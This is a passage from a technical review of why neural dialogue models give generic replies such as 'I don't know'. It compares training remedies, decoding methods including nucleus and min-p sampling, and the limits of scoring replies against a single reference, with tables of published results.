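Jiang and de Rijke trained an encoder-decoder and plotted its word probabilities as it answered a message about recognising the brilliance in everyone. The highest probability tended to rise with each word, and the last few words were poor. One version of the model started to repeat itself, and another produced the irrelevant word "overlapping". They call this a snowball effect, in which the message has less influence as the reply gets longer, so a problem in the early probabilities affects later words. They diagnose the problem as over-confidence, which is often a symptom of overfitting (learning the training examples so closely that the model does worse on new ones).

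Two plots for a single message are weak evidence of over-confidence. A model's confidence can rise for good reason, since "know" is easy to guess after "I don't". The model is over-confident only if its predictions are right less often than its probabilities imply, for example if the words it gives a probability of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time. Jiang and de Rijke didn't compare the model's probabilities with how often its predictions were right.

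As a remedy they suggest the confidence penalty from Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a similar term stops a model from settling on one action too early. The loss for each word becomes

loss = −log p(correct word) − β × H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, summed over all the words w in the vocabulary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a vocabulary of four words, a model that gives the correct word a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17, and one that gives 0.7 and 0.1 each has an entropy of 0.94. Without the penalty, the more confident model has the lower loss, 0.03 against 0.36. Once β exceeds about 0.42, the less confident model has the lower loss.

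Label smoothing changes the training target instead. Ordinary training sets the recorded word's target probability to 1, while label smoothing sets it to, say, 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Pereyra and colleagues show that label smoothing and the confidence penalty are closely related. Both penalise the KL divergence between the model's prediction and a uniform distribution, but they take the divergence in opposite directions. In tests that did not include conversation, both methods helped with images, translation and speech, and the confidence penalty lowered language-modelling perplexity from 78.4 to 74.7.

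### Giving common words less weight

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, attribute the over-confidence to an imbalance in the loss. They argue that because every occurrence of a word adds to the total, common words make up most of it and training concentrates on them. In their encoder-decoder's test output, 72% of the replies began with "I", compared with 14% in the training data.

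Their frequency-aware cross-entropy (FACE) therefore multiplies the loss for each word by a weight:

weight = 1 − (frequency of the word) / (frequency of the most common word)

The most common word gets a weight of 0, a word half as common gets 0.5, and a rare word gets nearly 1. FACE then rescales the weights to average 1. The version that worked best overall takes the frequencies from the model's own replies. The model trains first with the ordinary loss and then with FACE, because training with FACE from the start didn't give consistent gains.

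On subtitles, FACE raised distinct-2 from 0.086 to 0.205. Almost half of that gain came from training for longer with smaller batches, which alone raised the ordinary model to 0.142. On Twitter, where the extra training made no difference, FACE raised distinct-2 from 0.177 to 0.242. The confidence penalty had less effect, reaching 0.156 on subtitles and 0.182 on Twitter. Judges who compared replies to 1,000 Twitter conversations preferred FACE to the ordinary model by 39% to 22%.

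The explanation is less convincing than the results. Common words should make up more of the loss, because this is how a model learns that they are common. If "I" opens 14% of the training replies, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives it an average probability of 14% as the first word. Under FACE, the loss is lowest when each word's probability is proportional to its true probability times its weight, so a word with a weight of zero would never appear. FACE makes the probabilities less accurate so that greedy search will choose better words. That may be worth doing, but it doesn't correct badly learned probabilities.

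### Pushing down over-used replies

In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) penalise whole replies. They measure the problem by the share of a model's output made up of its most frequent reply. They put this share at around 30% for their baseline models, although it ranges from 4% to 37% across the three datasets.

Negative training starts from a model that has already learned by maximum likelihood, and then goes through the training data again:

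- The model generates a reply to each message by greedy search.
- The program counts how often that exact reply has come up in the last 200 batches of 64 messages.
- If the share is above a threshold, such as 1%, one update lowers the log probability of the generated reply and another raises that of the recorded reply.

The second update is meant to preserve what the model already does well. The table gives the share of the most frequent reply, using the stricter of the two thresholds that He and Glass report for each dataset.

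| Conversations | People | Likelihood | MMI-antiLM | Negative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support | 1.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Switchboard | 10.0% | 37.4% | 23% | 9.8% |
| Film subtitles | 0.47% | 20% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

Negative training brought the share close to the human level on all three datasets. Perplexity rose from 70.8 to 75.7 on subtitles but only slightly on the other two. On Switchboard and subtitles, MMI produced more varied word sequences, even though it repeated its most common reply more often.

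The method can only detect exact repetition, so a model could escape the penalty by rewording "I don't know". Every penalised reply also ends with the end-of-sentence symbol, so the model learned to avoid that symbol and produced long, ungrammatical replies. He and Glass reduced the penalty on the symbol to a tenth. When they removed that penalty altogether, the replies became extremely short.

Human judges preferred the retrained model's replies to the baseline's by 21% to 14% on Ubuntu, 36% to 18% on Switchboard and 23% to 19% on subtitles, and rated the rest as ties. But some of the retrained model's replies had nothing to do with the message. When a dog owner on Switchboard said that "these are long haired", the baseline answered "I don't know" and the retrained model answered "I've been in a very very good shape".

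### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues use a gentler penalty. For each word c that the model should avoid, they add

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p(c))

The penalty is 2.30 when the unwanted word has a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and only 0.01 at 0.01, so it shrinks as the word becomes unlikely. Negative training has no such limit because log p can keep falling indefinitely, which is one reason He and Glass need a threshold and a second update.

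Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, adapted the penalty to conversation. The model generates a reply to each training message, and the total loss is

loss = −Σ log p(recorded word) − α × Σ β(w) × log(1 − p(w))

The first sum runs over the words of the recorded reply and the second over the words w of the generated reply. All the probabilities depend on the message and the earlier words. The weight β depends on how much the model overuses a word:

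β(w) = p_model(w) × log [p_model(w) / p_human(w)]

Here p_model is the word's share of the model's recent output and p_human is its share of human replies. A word that makes up 6% of the model's output and 4% of human replies has a weight of 0.06 × log 1.5, or about 0.024. A word that the model doesn't overuse has no penalty.

They started from a transformer trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples and trained it further on ConvAI2, a set of chats between people with assigned personas. To measure the effect, they sorted the vocabulary into four classes that account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the words people use. F1 measures how similar a reply is to the reference by counting the words they share.

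| Source of the replies | Most common | Medium | Rare | Rarest | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Likelihood, greedy search | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 0.199 | 11.4 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 0.190 | 12.5 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 0.174 | 14.4 |
| Likelihood, sampling | 39.4% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 10.1% | 0.141 | 11.4 |

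With a strong enough penalty, the model used the most common words about as often as people do, but it still used too few of the rarest words. In tests of two settings, judges were significantly more likely to choose the unlikelihood model than the likelihood model as a partner for a long conversation.

The bottom row, which comes from sampling the ordinary model with no penalty, is evidence against the view that the probabilities are at fault. It is within one percentage point of the human figure in every class, so the model had learned how often people use common words and overused them only when greedy search picked the most probable word each time. The strongest unlikelihood penalty raised perplexity, which means it made the model worse at predicting what people said.

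A model that ignored the message completely could still match the overall frequencies, so matching them doesn't prove that the probabilities are good. The low F1 for sampling doesn't prove that they are bad either, since a random draw will often differ from the one recorded reply even if it's a sensible answer.

Unlikelihood training can also promote the wrong words. Welleck and colleagues work out how one training step, with a single unwanted word c, changes the score of any word w that is neither the recorded word nor c. The change is proportional to

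−p(w) × [1 − α × p(c) / (1 − p(c))]

With α = 1, this becomes positive when p(c) is above 0.5. Penalising a word that the model strongly expects therefore raises the scores of all the other words, whether or not they make sense. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) attributes the word-level version's poor performance to this promotion of irrelevant words. Welleck and colleagues also have a version that penalises repetition in text the model has generated, and found it more effective.

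### The remedies compared on one model

In *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested these methods on the same transformer, using greedy search throughout. They also object that ordinary label smoothing gives "fun" and "bank" the same small target probability after "I make the robots seem more", although "fun" is much more plausible. It also sets the same target probability for the recorded word at every position, although some words in a sentence are far easier to predict than others.

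Their adaptive version changes both parts of the target. It sets the recorded word's target probability to roughly the highest probability that the model currently gives to any word, with a lower limit. Once the model gives the right word a fairly high probability, training stops pushing that probability higher. A small extra decoder divides the rest among the other words. It uses the words on both sides of the gap, but not the missing word itself, so it can give a better-fitting word such as "fun" a larger share than "bank".

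| Training | distinct-2, DailyDialog | distinct-2, subtitles | BLEU-4, DailyDialog | BLEU-4, subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.094 | 0.099 | 2.61 | 2.57 |
| Label smoothing | 0.088 | 0.131 | 2.86 | 3.84 |
| Confidence penalty | 0.129 | 0.127 | 3.79 | 3.12 |
| Frequency-aware loss | 0.110 | 0.141 | 3.06 | 2.70 |
| Negative training | 0.092 | 0.130 | 3.60 | 2.71 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.130 | 0.116 | 4.61 | 2.96 |
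| Adaptive label smoothing | 0.235 | 0.229 | 11.01 | 4.75 |
| People | 0.377 | 0.432 | – | – |

The older remedies gave small, unreliable improvements. Label smoothing and negative training slightly reduced diversity on DailyDialog but increased it by about a third on subtitles. At best, these methods reached about a third of the human score. Adaptive label smoothing did much better, and both of its parts contributed. Fixing the probability of the recorded word lowered distinct-2 on DailyDialog to 0.132, and splitting the remaining probability evenly among the other words lowered it to 0.150.

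One result does support the idea that models learn word probabilities badly in ordinary training. On DailyDialog, the model's top choice matched the word in the human reply 44.2% of the time after adaptive label smoothing, compared with 38.6% after ordinary training. On subtitles, the figures were 43.9% and 41.6%. The method therefore improved the model's predictions of people's replies and also made its own replies more varied. Part of the improvement may come from the extra decoder, which shares an encoder with the main one and could help it learn.

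The evidence on over-confidence itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues plotted the probabilities each model gave to common words in subtitles. The frequency-aware model still gave many of them extremely high probabilities, even though it was the second most diverse model on that dataset. So a model can produce more varied replies without becoming much less confident.

Judges favored adaptive label smoothing more strongly for informativeness than for overall preference. On DailyDialog, it beat plain likelihood training by 28 percentage points for informativeness and 17 for overall preference. It beat ordinary label smoothing by 25 points for informativeness but only 3 for overall preference, and the 3-point difference wasn't statistically significant.

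### Does the model prefer "I don't know" to the right answer?

Khayrallah and Sedoc test a model's preference for generic replies without generating any replies. Their measure, Relative Utterance Quantity (RUQ), is named after quantity, Grice's term for informativeness. For each training message, it compares the average log probability per word that the model gives the recorded reply with the average it gives "I don't know." The RUQ score is the share of messages for which the recorded reply has the higher average. Khayrallah and Sedoc expect the recorded replies to score higher because the model was trained on them.

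They trained transformers on DailyDialog and on a version with generic replies removed by Csaky and colleagues' entropy filter. For each dataset, they searched through combinations of vocabulary size, learning rate, dropout and label smoothing, and kept the model with the highest METEOR score against several reference replies. Crowdworkers rated replies to 100 messages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data and settings | RUQ, training | RUQ, test | METEOR | Fluency | Coherence | Interestingness |
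|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, baseline | 28.5% | 12.2% | 12.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Full data, tuned | 95.3% | 35.7% | 17.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data, baseline | 37.9% | 15.5% | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered data, tuned | 89.2% | 30.7% | 17.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| People | – | – | – | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The winning model on the full data kept the baseline's vocabulary of about 4,000 word pieces, but its main dropout rate went from 0.4 to zero and its label smoothing from 0.2 to 0.4. Jiang and de Rijke would recommend more label smoothing. Dropout, however, is meant to keep a model from learning its training examples too closely, so removing it would not be expected to help if the problem were overfitting, and the baseline seems to have learned those examples too loosely.

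Much of the tuned model's improvement may be memorisation. It scored "I don't know" above the recorded reply 5% of the time on the training data, but 64% of the time on messages it hadn't seen. The baseline did so 88% of the time on those unseen messages.

A low RUQ score also doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong. Even a model with perfect probabilities can rank "I don't know" above each of many specific replies, and avoiding this would require memorizing which reply went with which message. A more direct test would add up the probability of "I don't know" over many messages and compare the total with how often people say it.

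Tuning improved METEOR much more than it improved the human ratings. On the full data, METEOR rose by 40% and BLEU-4 against a single reference rose from 3.0 to 12.9, but human ratings of interestingness rose by only 0.1 and of coherence by 0.3. In a separate test on 480 messages, judges preferred the baseline 36.3% of the time and the tuned model 36.5%. One possible reason is that some test conversations resemble training conversations, so a model that has memorised its training replies can reproduce a reference without being better at conversation in general. Khayrallah and Sedoc don't report checking for this.

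The tuned model trained on filtered data had the highest interestingness of the four, 3.3, but the lowest coherence. The instructions to the judges may have contributed to this. In one example, the reply "I like pancakes" to a question about someone's work had a suggested score of 3 for interestingness and 1 for coherence, so a reply could score fairly well on interestingness without answering the message.

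This model ranked the recorded reply above "I don't know" less often than the tuned full-data model did, but its replies were more interesting. RUQ tests only one phrase at a time, so a model can score well against "I don't know" and still produce something equally bland. The results are a good reason to tune a model properly before blaming its objective or structure. They give less support to the claim that better word probabilities alone would make its replies interesting.

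## The view that choosing the most probable reply is the mistake

In the unlikelihood experiments, an ordinary model overused common words under greedy search but not when it sampled. The model's word probabilities may therefore be good enough, and the overuse may come from always choosing the most probable reply.

Suppose 8% of people would answer a certain message with "I don't know", and the other 92% would give one of a hundred specific replies, all equally common. Each specific reply then has a probability of 0.92%. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly still ranks "I don't know" first, because it is almost nine times as probable as any other reply. An exact search for the most probable reply therefore always returns it, while sampling returns it about 8% of the time, as often as people say it. Better training can't change this, because the model's probabilities are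 already correct.

The most probable outcome is often atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence is very unlikely to occur.

Even a partial preference for probable replies brings generic replies back. With a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole replies, the share of "I don't know" rises from 8% to 43%, and at 0.25 it reaches 98%. (Real systems apply temperature word by word, so their figures depend on which words the replies share.) *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes another compromise, sample-and-rank, which draws several complete replies and keeps the most probable one. With 20 draws from the distribution above, there is an 81% chance that at least one is "I don't know", which is then kept because it is the most probable.

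### The objection that sampling only adds noise

In a footnote, Li and colleagues considered sampling but rejected it because they wanted to find a proper objective and optimise it exactly, not "cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it". They took a similar view of greedy search, attributing its greater variety to search errors.

The objection does not hold for the example above, because the random draws there reproduce the spread of human replies, and likelihood is a good objective for learning that spread.

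The objection to sampling is stronger for a real model, which gives a little probability to thousands of unsuitable words. If each word has a 4% chance of being unsuitable, a 15-word reply has a 46% chance of containing at least one. Sampling also can't guarantee the single good reply that Li and colleagues wanted, since it will sometimes draw the dull one. But their own remedy, as they tested it, also changed only how the system picks a reply, not how it is trained.

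### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Most sampling methods try to keep the variety and exclude unsuitable words. Suppose a model has written "I'm going to the" and gives five sensible next words a total probability of 0.96, and 40 words that make no sense here a probability of 0.001 each. The table uses these made-up numbers.

| Next word | Unchanged | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
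|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cinema | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| pub | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| gym | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| library | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.11 |
| opera | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 unsuitable words, together | 0.04 | <0.001 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

A low temperature nearly eliminates the unsuitable words, but it also makes "opera" rare. A high temperature brings the probabilities of the sensible words closer together and gives the unsuitable ones more than a third of the total probability.

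Angela Fan and colleagues introduced top-k sampling for story writing in 2018. It keeps the k most probable words and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p, in 2019. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to at least p, here the first four.

The size of that set changes from word to word. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that this helps because a fixed k can include gibberish when one word dominates and exclude good words when many are about equally likely. After "I don't", for example, "know" may have nearly all the probability, but top-k with k = 3 would still include two other words.

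Diverse beam search modifies beam search to make the candidates more varied. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) describes a version by Ashwin Vijayakumar and colleagues that divides the candidates into groups and lowers a candidate's score if another group already contains a similar one. Li's version instead penalises the lower-ranked continuations of each partial reply.

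### Quality and diversity in one formula

Comparing these methods is hard because each has a setting that trades quality for variety. A cautious setting of one method can look better than a loose setting of another even if the methods are equally good. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, therefore combine the two aims in one goal:

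G = Q + λH

Q is the average human rating of the generated texts, H is the entropy of the distribution they come from, and λ is the weight given to diversity. In the example with 101 replies, search has an entropy of 0 and sampling has 4.5 (with natural logarithms). Sampling therefore meets the goal better unless its average rating is more than 4.5λ below that of search.

λ can be close to zero for translation, but Zhang and colleagues want a large value for dialogue, where they consider an occasional odd remark much better than constantly repeating the safest one. H measures the diversity of replies to a single message, but it counts a reworded "I don't know" as a different text.

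They compared decoders at equal entropy instead of fixing λ. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and gave it the first 20 words of each of 48 news articles. Four decoders generated ten continuations per prompt at each of five settings. Crowdworkers labelled five continuations at a time on a scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The researchers then turned the labels into pairs, scoring +1 for the better text, −1 for the worse and 0 for a tie. This produced more than 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 samples.

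Plain sampling had the most diversity and the lowest quality. As the settings became stricter, diversity fell and quality rose. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling were about equally good when compared at the same entropy, over a wide range of entropies. They differed only when diversity was low, where nucleus sampling did best and temperature worst. Raters agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. But the ranking stayed the same when the team repeated part of the study.

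Zhang and colleagues blame the training objective for the poor quality of plain sampling. Likelihood training penalises a model heavily for giving human text almost no probability, but much less for giving some probability to nonsense. This supports part of Li's complaint, although the problem here is too much probability on bad text rather than on dull text.

### The likelihood trap

Zhang and colleagues tested whether any quality gain from more cautious settings extends to the most probable text. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 texts that ranged from very improbable to very probable. Ratings rose with probability up to a log probability of about −58 and then fell. They call this the likelihood trap.

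Each continuation had exactly 30 tokens (words or parts of words), so the turning point corresponds to an average probability of about 0.14 per token. One of the examples has a log probability of −14, which averages about 0.63 per token. It finishes a sentence about the Atlanta Falcons and then starts copying the prompt word for word. A sensible continuation of the same prompt had a log probability of −74.

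Fewer than one in 200 of the model's samples lay beyond the turning point, so plain sampling almost never produces text in that region, whereas searching for the most probable text leads directly there.

Zhang and colleagues also built a decoder, selective sampling, to exploit this finding. It draws complete texts, discards those beyond the turning point, and favours the more probable of the rest. This is equivalent to applying temperature to whole texts, which can give different results from applying it to each word. Suppose a text is equally likely to start with word A or word B. A leads to two texts with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and B leads to two with 0.25 each. Word-by-word temperature leaves A and B at 50% each at any setting, but a whole-text temperature of 0.5 raises A to 58% because A leads to the most probable text.

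Selective sampling did worse than all the other decoders. One likely reason is that a single cutoff suited some prompts badly and removed nearly half of their samples. In another test, raters preferred texts sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to plain samples with the same total probability, so total probability is not all that matters. Avoiding individual bad words may matter more, which would be a deeper reason for selective sampling's poor result.

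The experiment used continuations of news articles, not replies in conversation. Each continuation had a fixed length of 30 tokens, which ruled out a bare "I don't know", so the problem appeared as repetition. The experiment shows that the most probable text can be bad, but it doesn't show that choosing the most probable reply is what makes replies generic.

### Tests on conversations

Sampling looks less attractive in a comparison that used dialogue. Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, trained an encoder-decoder on film subtitles and used each method to generate ten replies to each of 100 film lines. Three crowdworkers judged whether each reply was fluent, adequate and interesting. The table gives the share of positive judgments and distinct-2 computed over the ten replies to the same line.

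| Source of the replies | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 73% | 64% | – |
| Plain sampling | 55% | 30% | 39% | 0.87 |
| Sampling, τ = 0.7 | 76% | 40% | 39% | 0.80 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 75% | 42% | 39% | 0.80 |
| Beam search | 95% | 62% | 34% | 0.45 |
| Beam search with similarity penalty | 92% | 60% | 37% | 0.37 |
| Iterative beam search | 90% | 52% | 34% | 0.74 |

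Top-k sampling scored 5 percentage points higher than beam search for interest and 20 points lower for adequacy. The similarity penalty, a form of Vijayakumar's method, made replies slightly more interesting but lowered distinct-2. Iterative beam search, which runs the search several times and excludes the partial replies it has already explored, made the wording far more varied without making the replies more interesting.

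The judges saw several replies to one message, so they never saw the same dull reply repeated across messages. This favours beam search, because that repetition is the main complaint about generic replies. Ippolito and colleagues also propose generating 100 candidates, grouping similar ones and keeping probable replies from different groups. They report that this can increase diversity without reducing quality.

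Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, had people hold conversations of at least five turns with a model that played an assigned persona. Participants rated each conversation from 1 to 4, and the researchers corrected for how generous each rater was. More thorough search led to higher ratings than greedy search, which seems to contradict the case against choosing the most probable reply.

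But the beam size was only 5, because larger beams had worked less well in early trials. The beam searches also discarded any candidate that contained a repeated word sequence, and the experiment didn't include sampling. The experiment shows that a moderate search can beat a less thorough one. People didn't give their highest ratings to the search method with the best combination of probability and diversity, so neither measure was a reliable guide to what they liked.

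Variety is more clearly harmful when a reply must stick to facts. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) tested chatbots that drew on retrieved documents. Beam search replies had the highest word overlap with the reference replies. Nucleus sampling with a low p came close on that measure, but its replies overlapped less with the documents, which suggests they contained more invented facts. The scores fell further with a higher p or with top-k sampling.

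Outside conversation, a decoder can sometimes improve both reference-matching and diversity scores. *IFDID* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2022) raises the probability of words related to the input, then removes words that are much more or less surprising than the average under the model's predictions. On tasks such as writing stories and product descriptions, it reports a gain of 1.24 in ROUGE and a distinct-2 62.5% higher than with traditional methods. Some of these tasks require the output to mention given words, so favouring those words should raise ROUGE, but a chatbot that favoured words related to the message might merely echo it.

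### Min-p sampling and its critics

Later methods aimed to make high temperatures usable. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced min-p sampling, which keeps every word whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest one:

keep w if p(w) ≥ p_base × p_max

In the earlier example, at a temperature of 2, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would include 30 of the 40 unsuitable words, with a combined probability of 31%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.019. Each unsuitable word has a probability of only 0.009, so min-p excludes all 40 and keeps the five sensible words.

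Nguyen and colleagues report gains on science questions, school mathematics and creative writing, mostly at high temperatures. They also asked people to rate stories written by a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, and 54 participants passed the attention checks. The table gives average ratings out of 10 for the settings meant to produce more diversity.

| Temperature | Quality: plain | Quality: nucleus | Quality: min-p | Diversity: plain | Diversity: nucleus | Diversity: min-p |
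|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

Min-p leads throughout, but many of the gaps are small. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the data and found that the original version had left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the total. It had also pooled all the settings into one test, including some that limited nucleus sampling to little variety by using p = 0.1. When they tested the 12 comparisons in the table separately, min-p was significantly better in five. After they corrected for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at a temperature of 3 remained significant. At that temperature, min-p's quality was still lower than that of plain sampling at a temperature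 of 1.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study with longer stories and different settings, and they say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the same results weaken those findings, because min-p outscored other methods only under conditions where its own scores were lower than they were elsewhere.

They also tested four sampling methods on school mathematics, using about 6,000 GPU hours. When every method had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p had no consistent advantage, although it scored higher on 2 of 12 models with one prompt format. They accept that min-p may help at high temperatures, and limit their conclusions to the original evidence and new tests with the original code.

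### Results from 2026

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 open models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice test, mainly because their output rambled or contained no answer. Most deployed systems default to temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0.

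Removing improbable words recovered most of that loss. But for models that stayed accurate, no method clearly beat plain sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although the data are consistent with a gain of up to 9. La Rosa didn't measure diversity, so these methods might still help in conversation.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) explain in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling can be hard to tell apart because they all keep the top of the same ranked list and differ only in where they cut it. The texts they produce almost always diverge at some point, but accuracy hardly changes. On an advanced mathematics test, detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy would take about 210 answers per question.

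Human ratings of open-ended text provide similar evidence. In *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025), judges compared a new method with nucleus sampling 50 times and rated the quality equal 29 times. For diversity, they preferred nucleus sampling 24 times and the new method 11 times.

The test closest to everyday chat comes from *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose method cuts off the list of candidate words where their ranked scores drop sharply. A judge model chose its creative writing over that of greedy search up to 58.6% of the time. In a small human evaluation, min-k won 37.5% of comparisons with another recent sampler and lost 33.5%. The benefit was modest even against greedy search, perhaps partly because post-training had already narrowed the choice of words.

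## Whether scoring against one reference penalises varied replies

In the unlikelihood experiments, sampling gave a model a human-like vocabulary but lowered its word overlap with the reference replies. The sampled replies may have been worse, or they may have been good but different from the references. Similarity to a reference may inherently conflict with diversity, or the two may conflict only because most test sets include just one of many acceptable replies.

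### A worked example

Suppose that a message has four good specific replies and that people are equally likely to give any of them. The test set contains only one of these as the reference. A metric gives a specific reply 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, so each of the four scores 0.25 on average. A generic reply scores 0.3 whichever reply is the reference, because it shares a few common words with all four.

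| What the model does | Average score, one reference | Average score, best match among all four |
|---|---|---|
| Samples the four replies as often as people give them | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always gives the same specific reply | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always gives the generic reply | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model that has learned exactly how people reply scores lower than a program that always says "I don't know" when replies are compared with one reference, but much higher when they are compared with all four. The replies are the same in both cases, so the conflict between matching references and diversity here comes entirely from the missing references.

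A larger test set would not help, because scoring against one reference favours the generic reply on average, and more messages would only make that result more certain. In maximum likelihood training, by contrast, having one reply per message makes the loss noisier but doesn't change which model does best.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. If people give a certain specific reply with probability p, that reply matches the reference with probability p, so its average score is p. The best a model can do with specific replies is to give the likeliest one every time, which earns p_max. A generic reply with a partial score of g therefore wins when

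g > p_max

Sampling also can't score above p_max, the probability of the likeliest reply, on average. A model that draws each reply as often as people give it matches the reference with probability Σ p² over the replies. With three replies at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampling averages 0.38 and always giving the likeliest reply averages 0.5. Scoring against a single reference therefore never rewards varying the replies to one message, and usually penalises it. It penalises diversity across the corpus only when the generic reply is the likeliest.

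### Why the conflict depends on the metric

Real metrics also give some credit to a specific reply that doesn't match. If that credit is m, a specific reply averages p + (1 − p)m, and the generic reply wins when

(g − m) / (1 − m) > p_max

The result therefore depends on how far the generic reply scores above an unrelated specific one. Under embedding similarity this lead can be large, because words like "I" and "know" occur in all kinds of sentences, and a reply made of them is moderately close to almost any reference. If a matching reply scores 1, a generic one 0.6 and a mismatched specific one 0.5, the generic reply has the higher expected score unless some specific reply has more than a 20% chance of matching the reference, and few open questions have an answer that common.

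Under BLEU-4, a stock phrase has only a small lead over a specific reply, because it seldom shares a four-word sequence with a specific reference. If the stock phrase averages 0.01 and the specific reply averages 0.005 when it doesn't match the reference, the specific reply needs only a 0.5% chance of an exact match to have the higher expected score. Every exact wording may be less likely than that, but different wordings of the same answer share phrases, so a specific reply can still get a partial score.

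This helps to explain why BLEU and distinct-n rose together when Li and colleagues reranked replies by mutual information. The generic replies they removed had low BLEU scores, so removing them could not lower BLEU much. BLEU also penalises short stock phrases for their brevity. Tuning for BLEU helped to raise the score, as did having several references per message in the Twitter test. Only the study's film test used a single reference, although Liu and colleagues describe the study as using one. Metrics that count single words can behave differently, and ROUGE-1 fell when Wu and colleagues' ranking penalty made replies more informative.

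### How well similarity scores agree with people

If one reference is a poor standard, similarity scores should agree poorly with human ratings. Liu and colleagues tested this on casual Twitter conversations and on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. For each dataset, they took 20 conversations and collected five replies to each: one picked at random from the test set, two from systems that retrieve existing replies, one generated by a neural model, and one written by a person.

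Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the others'. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the same replies. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Asterisks mark statistically significant results at the 5% level.

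| Score compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36* | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34* | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Embedding average | 0.23* | −0.14 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21* | 0.05 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21* | 0.09 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.95* | 0.96* |

The raters agreed closely, so careless rating doesn't explain the weak correlations. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest that good technical answers depend on specific terms that the systems rarely produce, and that the range of possible answers may be wider.

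The BLEU-4 result is less meaningful than it looks because only four replies scored above one in a billion. The other scores differed only because smoothing let shorter matches have a slight effect, so BLEU-4 was in effect a noisy version of BLEU-2. Part of BLEU-2's agreement with human ratings came from words with little meaning, since the correlation fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and common function words. BLEU also dropped sharply when a reply and its reference differed in length by more than about six words, although the human ratings hardly changed.

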